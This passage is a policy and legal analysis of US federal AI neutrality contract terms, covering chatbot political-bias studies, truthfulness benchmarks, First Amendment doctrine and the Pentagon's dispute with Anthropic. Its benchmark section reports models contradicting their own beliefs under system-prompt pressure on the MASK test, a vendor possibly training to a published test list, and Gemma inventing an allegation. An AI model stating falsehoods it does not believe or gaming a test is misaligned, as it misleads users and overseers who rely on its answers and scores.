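*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest.

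Agreement across parties makes this the most persuasive evidence of slant, because it is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But raters can mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant, and Hall acknowledges that an answer people see as neutral may be wrong. Surveys on this scale also cost too much to repeat for every model update. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality. A vendor could make the same inexpensive change during a cure period.

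The Washington Post put questions from that study to newer models and limited answers to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It asked every question five times to check consistency. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, and a model used as a second scorer agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the figure for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was 70%, while Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side on 43% of about 29 issues and never only the right-leaning side, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

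OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products. The 30-word limit left little room for two arguments, but Gemini's answers usually included both, so the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers.

Results for the same company still vary widely between tests. The Stanford raters saw DeepSeek's models as close to neutral on average, a year before the Post found DeepSeek strongly left-leaning. The model, the answer length and the scorer had all changed between the two tests. Grok was even-handed on Anthropic's pairs and more often left-leaning than right-leaning in the Post's test. But in Forum AI's test of chatbots on news questions, Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*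 (2026). An official who could choose the test after seeing the results could support a finding that Grok is even-handed, left-leaning or right-leaning.

### What counts as neutral?

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a neutral answer. One definition is equal treatment of both sides, which Anthropic's paired prompts measure. Taken literally, it gives fringe positions as much support as mainstream ones. When the Post asked whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments for and against. No other model gave arguments for conquest, and few voters in either party would call that omission a failure of neutrality.

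Public opinion is another possible baseline for measuring slant. Schaul pointed out that the OpenAI and DeepSeek models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported. But public opinion can change during a contract, and the national midpoint may be far from the views of the people an agency serves. Majority support also doesn't show that a policy is right.

A model can instead describe the arguments without taking sides. Users in the Stanford study liked this, though Harrison notes that a neutral stance could reinforce the status quo. OpenAI and Anthropic both count unjustified refusals against a model in their tests, so it can't be rated neutral just for refusing to answer.

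The last baseline is fidelity to evidence. *Polistemics* (2026) tests how well models handle information about German and Dutch parties. With good information, scores for the German parties were between 94% and 99%. Gaps between parties grew when the information was vague, contradictory or missing. When it was missing, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others. Most of the gaps came from unfaithful or badly calibrated answers, and little came from partiality. Apparent political bias may therefore be an accuracy problem that a vendor can fix with better source documents.

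Neither the order nor Vought's memo specifies which of these baselines to use or sets a passing score. Hall complained in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration "doesn’t yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias".

The choice matters most when the evidence favours one party's claim. For example, fraud did not change the result of the 2020 presidential election. Courts rejected the lawsuits, recounts in Georgia confirmed the result there, and Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. If a user asks whether fraud changed the result, a truthful answer supports what Democrats say and contradicts what Trump says.

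The question can be turned into a pair of prompts, one asking for the evidence that Joe Biden won and the other for the evidence that Trump did. An accurate model would make a strong case for Biden's victory and heavily qualify any case for Trump's. A grader looking for equally strong evidence would mark the pair as uneven. To pass, the model would have to inflate weak claims or cast doubt on well-supported ones, and either would violate truth-seeking. The same conflict can arise where the evidence favours Republicans, for instance on whether long school closures during the pandemic set back children's learning.

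OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. These rules are sensible, but somebody has to decide which questions are settled before anyone can score the answers. An agency could test factual questions for accuracy and value questions for symmetry, and show vendors how it had sorted them. Many political questions mix facts and values, so the sorting would itself cause arguments.

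### Testing truthfulness

Accuracy is easier to test, because the tester can often write an answer key in advance. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, for example, tests models on 41 topics without web search. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model would get that score with 70 right answers, 13 wrong ones and 17 abstentions out of 100, but also with 78 right, 21 wrong and one abstention. An agency that cares about whether a model admits uncertainty therefore needs all three figures as well as the score. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

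Calibration tests measure how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. xAI tested its models this way on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On a scale where zero is perfect, the calibration error was 0.19 for Grok 4.20, down from 0.58 for Grok 4. This is probably the closest available measure of compliance with the duty in GSA's clause to "acknowledge uncertainty", though GSA set no threshold.

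A model can be honest but inaccurate if it repeats a mistake it believes. The MASK benchmark measures honesty by eliciting a model's beliefs and then testing whether it contradicts them under pressure. Grok 4.20 did so in 27% of cases on xAI's modified version of the benchmark. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other recent Claude models because it more often followed system prompts to make claims that contradicted its beliefs, such as that the moon landing was faked. An integrator's system prompt can therefore make a model give false answers even when it has the correct information, so the agency would need to see that prompt before blaming the developer.

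Error rates on current events can be much higher. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, The Star reported. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it would be poor evidence for a breach of any one duty.

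None of these numbers measures how a chatbot would perform on a specific subject such as veterans' benefits. The agency could write several hundred questions from its own rules, record the correct answers and test the system it bought. If the chatbot repeatedly got the same eligibility rule wrong, the agency would have good evidence of the "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies that trigger the Energy Department's correction duty.

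### A worked example: 92 pairs out of 100

Suppose a contract requires a model to be even-handed on at least 95% of political requests. The agency runs 100 prompt pairs, and the model passes 92. If the pairs are a random sample of such requests, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true pass rate runs from about 85% to 96%. Since that range includes 95%, the test cannot show, at the usual scientific standard, whether the model meets the threshold.

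The standard of proof is lower in a contract dispute, where the government need only show that a breach is more likely than not. The agency could argue that a score of 92 is evidence of a failure. But a model whose true rate was exactly 95% would score 92 or lower about one time in eight, so that score is a weak basis for what the appeals court called a "drastic sanction".

If the model passed 92% of a larger sample of 1,350 pairs, the interval would narrow to roughly 90–93%, well below the threshold. But a larger sample doesn't fix grading errors. Anthropic's two graders disagreed on 8% of pairs, and the model in this example failed only eight pairs out of 100, so a different grader could change the result.

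The parties can avoid most of this by agreeing on the test beforehand. If the contract names the pairs, the grader, the model settings, the number of runs and the passing score, a model that scores below that mark has failed, and nobody needs to estimate its performance on every political question. A vendor could train its model to do well on a published list, so the agency might publish the method and sample questions while keeping some pairs back. GSA's right to run its own benchmarks gives it the access to run such a test, but a vendor has a much better defence if it first learns of the standard after failing it.

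Even a clear failure on an agreed test would not prove that the developer "intentionally" encoded a partisan judgment. The lean could come from an accident of training or from the model's guess about who was asking. A model's outputs also don't reliably show what its developer was trying to do. Elon Musk publicly promised to fix Grok's "woke" answers, and The New York Times tracked the effect of xAI's updates with an ideology survey. By July 2025, more than half the answers had moved right, but about a third had moved left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Someone who saw only the answers on abortion and discrimination might have inferred that Musk wanted the opposite of what he did.

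A good score doesn't rule out intentional bias, because a developer could have added a partisan instruction on a topic the test didn't cover. Some deliberate choices are easy to check because xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products and Anthropic publishes Claude's, but instructions to annotators are usually private.

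## Could the terms be used to punish a developer for its politics, and would courts prevent it?

The main danger is selective enforcement. Every LLM sometimes gets facts wrong or favors one side, so an official could use a loosely worded term to find almost any developer in breach.

In August 2026, four digital-rights groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Upturn, told GSA that the neutrality provision in the June draft was technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. According to EPIC (2026), they objected that GSA could use its own benchmarks to test models against standards it had not defined, such as "objectivity". They argued that an administration could then press developers to change their models to suit its aims by threatening them with termination and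 decommissioning costs. The groups wanted GSA to delete the provision and keep the draft's privacy and security protections.

GSA largely did so, and the groups softened their criticism. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT had told MeriTalk that the March draft was "the worst of both worlds", since it would strip out safeguards and scare off responsible companies. In October he told Will that the final clause left less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, agrees that agencies should test for bias. But she worries that officials could use GSA's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" as code for refusing to deal with a company whose content they dislike. The groups' original objections still apply to the Energy Department's clause.

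Civil rights groups have a separate complaint about Trump's order, in which he objects to ideas including systemic racism and unconscious bias. Developers rely on those ideas when they check whether a model treats people differently by race. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) raises the question of whether companies that try to fix discriminatory results in hiring, health care or housing would now lose federal work for being too "woke". Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, rejected the label, saying that some AI discriminates and some works for everyone.

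The order doesn't forbid that kind of testing, and it condemns discrimination by race or sex. A developer that made its model give identical job applications the same score should satisfy both camps. But a cautious lawyer might still advise against the work, because the order names suspect concepts and no safe practices. The administration also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to DEI from its AI risk framework, which takes away one document a developer could have cited in its defence.

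The order and Vought's memo give vendors some protection by promising them latitude and a chance to fix problems. But these safeguards apply once an agency has found a fault, and officials remain free to choose which vendors to scrutinize. Administrations of either party could abuse that freedom. A later Democratic administration, for example, could decide that xAI's model promotes "ideological dogmas" and use the same terms against it.

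### What the government may do as a buyer

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for their speech or forcing them to speak, but courts give the government much more freedom when it spends money than when it regulates. Brookings's conclusion that the order violates the First Amendment is therefore premature.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government could pay for one message without paying for its opposite, and that the clinics could still say what they liked outside the funded project. The government arguably has a stronger case with an agency's chatbot, because the chatbot answers the public on the agency's behalf and an agency can normally decide what to tell the public.

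Brookings also objects that the order is vague, and cites Justice Antonin Scalia's 2015 warning, in a case about a criminal sentencing law, that vague laws invite arbitrary power. But in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law that directed the arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The justices admitted that the wording was opaque and might be unacceptable in a criminal law, but thought imprecision less serious when the government acts as a patron. "Ideological neutrality" is no vaguer than "decency", so a vagueness challenge to the clause would probably fail.

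*Finley* left room to challenge an agency that uses a vague standard to penalise disfavoured views. In September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the National Endowment for the Arts, the agency sued in *Finley*, had done this by marking down projects that promoted "gender ideology". But the comparison with AI contracts is imperfect, because arts grants support the artists' own expression, while an agency buys software for its own use.

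Contractors also keep some speech rights. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish haulier said he lost his county contract for criticising the commissioners. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), a towing company said an Illinois city dropped it after its owner refused to support the mayor's campaign. The Supreme Court let both sue. In a case like Umbehr's, a judge weighs the contractor's right to speak against the government's legitimate interests as a buyer. Both businesses already worked with the government, and the Court left open whether a new bidder has the same protection. A developer that an agency never hired would therefore have a harder case than one whose contract it ended.

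The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions also limits the government's power to make someone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit or contract. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement by Congress that groups receiving money for HIV programmes adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court did so because the requirement governed what the groups professed even outside the funded programme.

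Officials can also break the law without imposing a formal condition. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the association had a plausible claim against a New York regulator who allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its advocacy. Federal officials could face a similar claim if they threatened a cloud company's contracts to make it drop a model they disfavoured.

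### Is a model's answer anyone's speech?

Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that it generally does, partly because companies choose how their models respond and partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) replies that a developer usually neither knows nor intends what a given answer will contain, so the answer is not the developer's message.

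The closest Supreme Court ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's choices about what to display as expression, and said a state could not override them to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence doubted that this protection would always extend to choices a company leaves to an AI tool. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

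For the neutrality terms, much may depend on where a model's slant came from. A slant absorbed from the internet is hard to describe as the developer's expression. A developer's deliberate decision about how its model should discuss abortion looks much more like an editorial choice, and the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments covers such decisions. That duty, whose breach would be the hardest for an agency to prove, may therefore also be the most open to constitutional challenge. A developer that lost a contract because of its chief executive's speeches would not need to show that its model's slant is speech, because the speeches clearly are.

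### Two versions of a neutrality term

Suppose an agency requires only that the chatbot it receives give balanced answers on policy, and the vendor writes a system prompt for the agency without changing its public product. *Rust* and *Finley* strongly favour the government in this case. A court would probably uphold the term, but the vendor could still sue if the agency enforced it to punish the vendor for unrelated criticism.

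If the agency refuses to buy from any developer whose public chatbot favours one side, or cites that chatbot's answers as proof of a breach, the condition controls what the company says to everyone else. The HIV funding case is then the closer precedent. If a court accepts that the outputs are expression, *Moody* also supports the developer's position.

The order falls between these examples. It covers only models that agencies buy, but it requires that they be "developed in accordance with" the principles, and a developer usually builds its government and public products on the same trained model. A vendor might retrain that shared model because a separate government version would cost too much. That alone probably wouldn't make the condition unconstitutional, since the vendor would be making the change to save money and not because the government demanded it. An agency would face less legal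 risk if it tested the delivered configuration and accepted a system prompt as a fix.

Courts have considered similar arguments in lawsuits over DEI certifications. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no DEI programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. That spring, Judge Matthew Kennelly in Chicago blocked the Labor Department from enforcing the certification, finding that it covered activities outside the federal grants and was unclear about which programmes the administration considered illegal. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, ruled for the government in another case. It reasoned that the certification, as written, only required recipients to follow existing law, but it allowed for later challenges to how the government applied it.

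That reasoning gives the neutrality terms limited support. No federal statute requires a chatbot to be ideologically neutral, so an agency can't say it is merely asking vendors to obey the law and would have to rely on its freedom as a buyer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most severe federal action against an AI developer so far came from a dispute over usage limits rather than truth-seeking or neutrality. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had not previously treated those limits as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement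 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in a memo that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. In the same part of the memo, he barred the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interfered with truthful answers, so he was already treating usage limits and political slant as related problems.

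At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

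On February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months to phase it out where necessary. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. GSA, Treasury, the State Department and others began to end their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

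Hegseth formally based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26. On August 27, she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation challenged in her court (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She found unlawful retaliation for speech, a denial of due process, and violations of the law on supply-chain risks. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

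Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. In a memo justifying the designation, a Pentagon official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The official also warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access or alter a deployed model. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build "its moral and policy judgments" into a later version, which resembles the neutrality order's concern about hidden ideology. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it.

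Anthropic lost in Washington. On April 8, a panel of the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation made under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes the panel's view of the speech claim, which was that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something isn't automatically punishing its speech, although Trump's "woke" remark was evidence that its speech was part of the reason.

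The judges also disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The statute covers sabotage, malicious functions and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, said Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable. CCIA shares her concern. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

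The two decisions concern different statutes, so the Washington ruling did not itself overturn Lin's. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

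### What the dispute means for the neutrality terms

The government used supply-chain powers in a dispute over usage limits. It did not accuse Claude of breaching the Unbiased AI Principles, so the case is evidence of political pressure on a developer but not of how agencies enforce the neutrality terms. The closest formal link between the dispute and those terms is GSA's March draft, which appeared days after the ban. The draft included neutrality rules, but it also would have required vendors to permit any lawful government use and barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA removed the lawful-use provision in June.

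Lin's ruling would help a developer less if an agency used an ordinary contract remedy, such as ending one contract, because the agency would get more deference. She declined to apply the balancing test from *Umbehr* because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private contractors went far beyond managing a contract. Anthropic would have won under that test too, she added, but largely because the measures were so broad.

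When a developer shows that its speech was a substantial motive, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. A failed bias test would also give it a ready reason to act, even if an official ordered the test out of spite. The developer would then want to know whether the agency had tested its rivals, and how they scored. Lin distinguished a 2026 case in which the government won despite some hostile remarks, because the order had a legitimate security basis and contained no retaliatory language. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises officials for attacking businesses on social media. Those attacks made retaliation unusually easy to prove, and a more discreet official would leave less evidence.

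The government's national security argument would be weaker in a dispute over, say, a benefits chatbot. A court would therefore be more likely to apply Lin's closer scrutiny than the deference the Washington panel showed the Pentagon. But a developer that won in court might still lose the contract. Lin's March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move lawfully to other suppliers.

### Pressure outside federal contracts

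Officials have also targeted public chatbots directly. In July 2025, shortly before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots were biased because they had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. According to Brookings, his letter said the answers appeared to "disregard objective historical facts". But the prompt asked for a ranking from best to worst, a judgement that facts cannot settle.

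Missouri was not buying anything, so it could not rely on the freedom a government has as a customer. If courts treat chatbot answers as expression, *Moody* would be a serious obstacle to penalties for a political ranking. Courts can also block retaliatory investigations. In May 2025 the appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had criticised Musk's social network X.

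In December 2025, Trump took a related approach by telling the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". That instruction targets state laws rather than developers, but it also depends on officials being able to tell a truthful output from an ideological one.

Senator Marsha Blackburn had a much stronger complaint than Missouri's. In autumn 2025 she told Google that its open model Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, and called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. An agency could have treated the false allegation as a truth-seeking failure without deciding whether Gemma was biased. Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio website within days, though no contract term or court order required it to.
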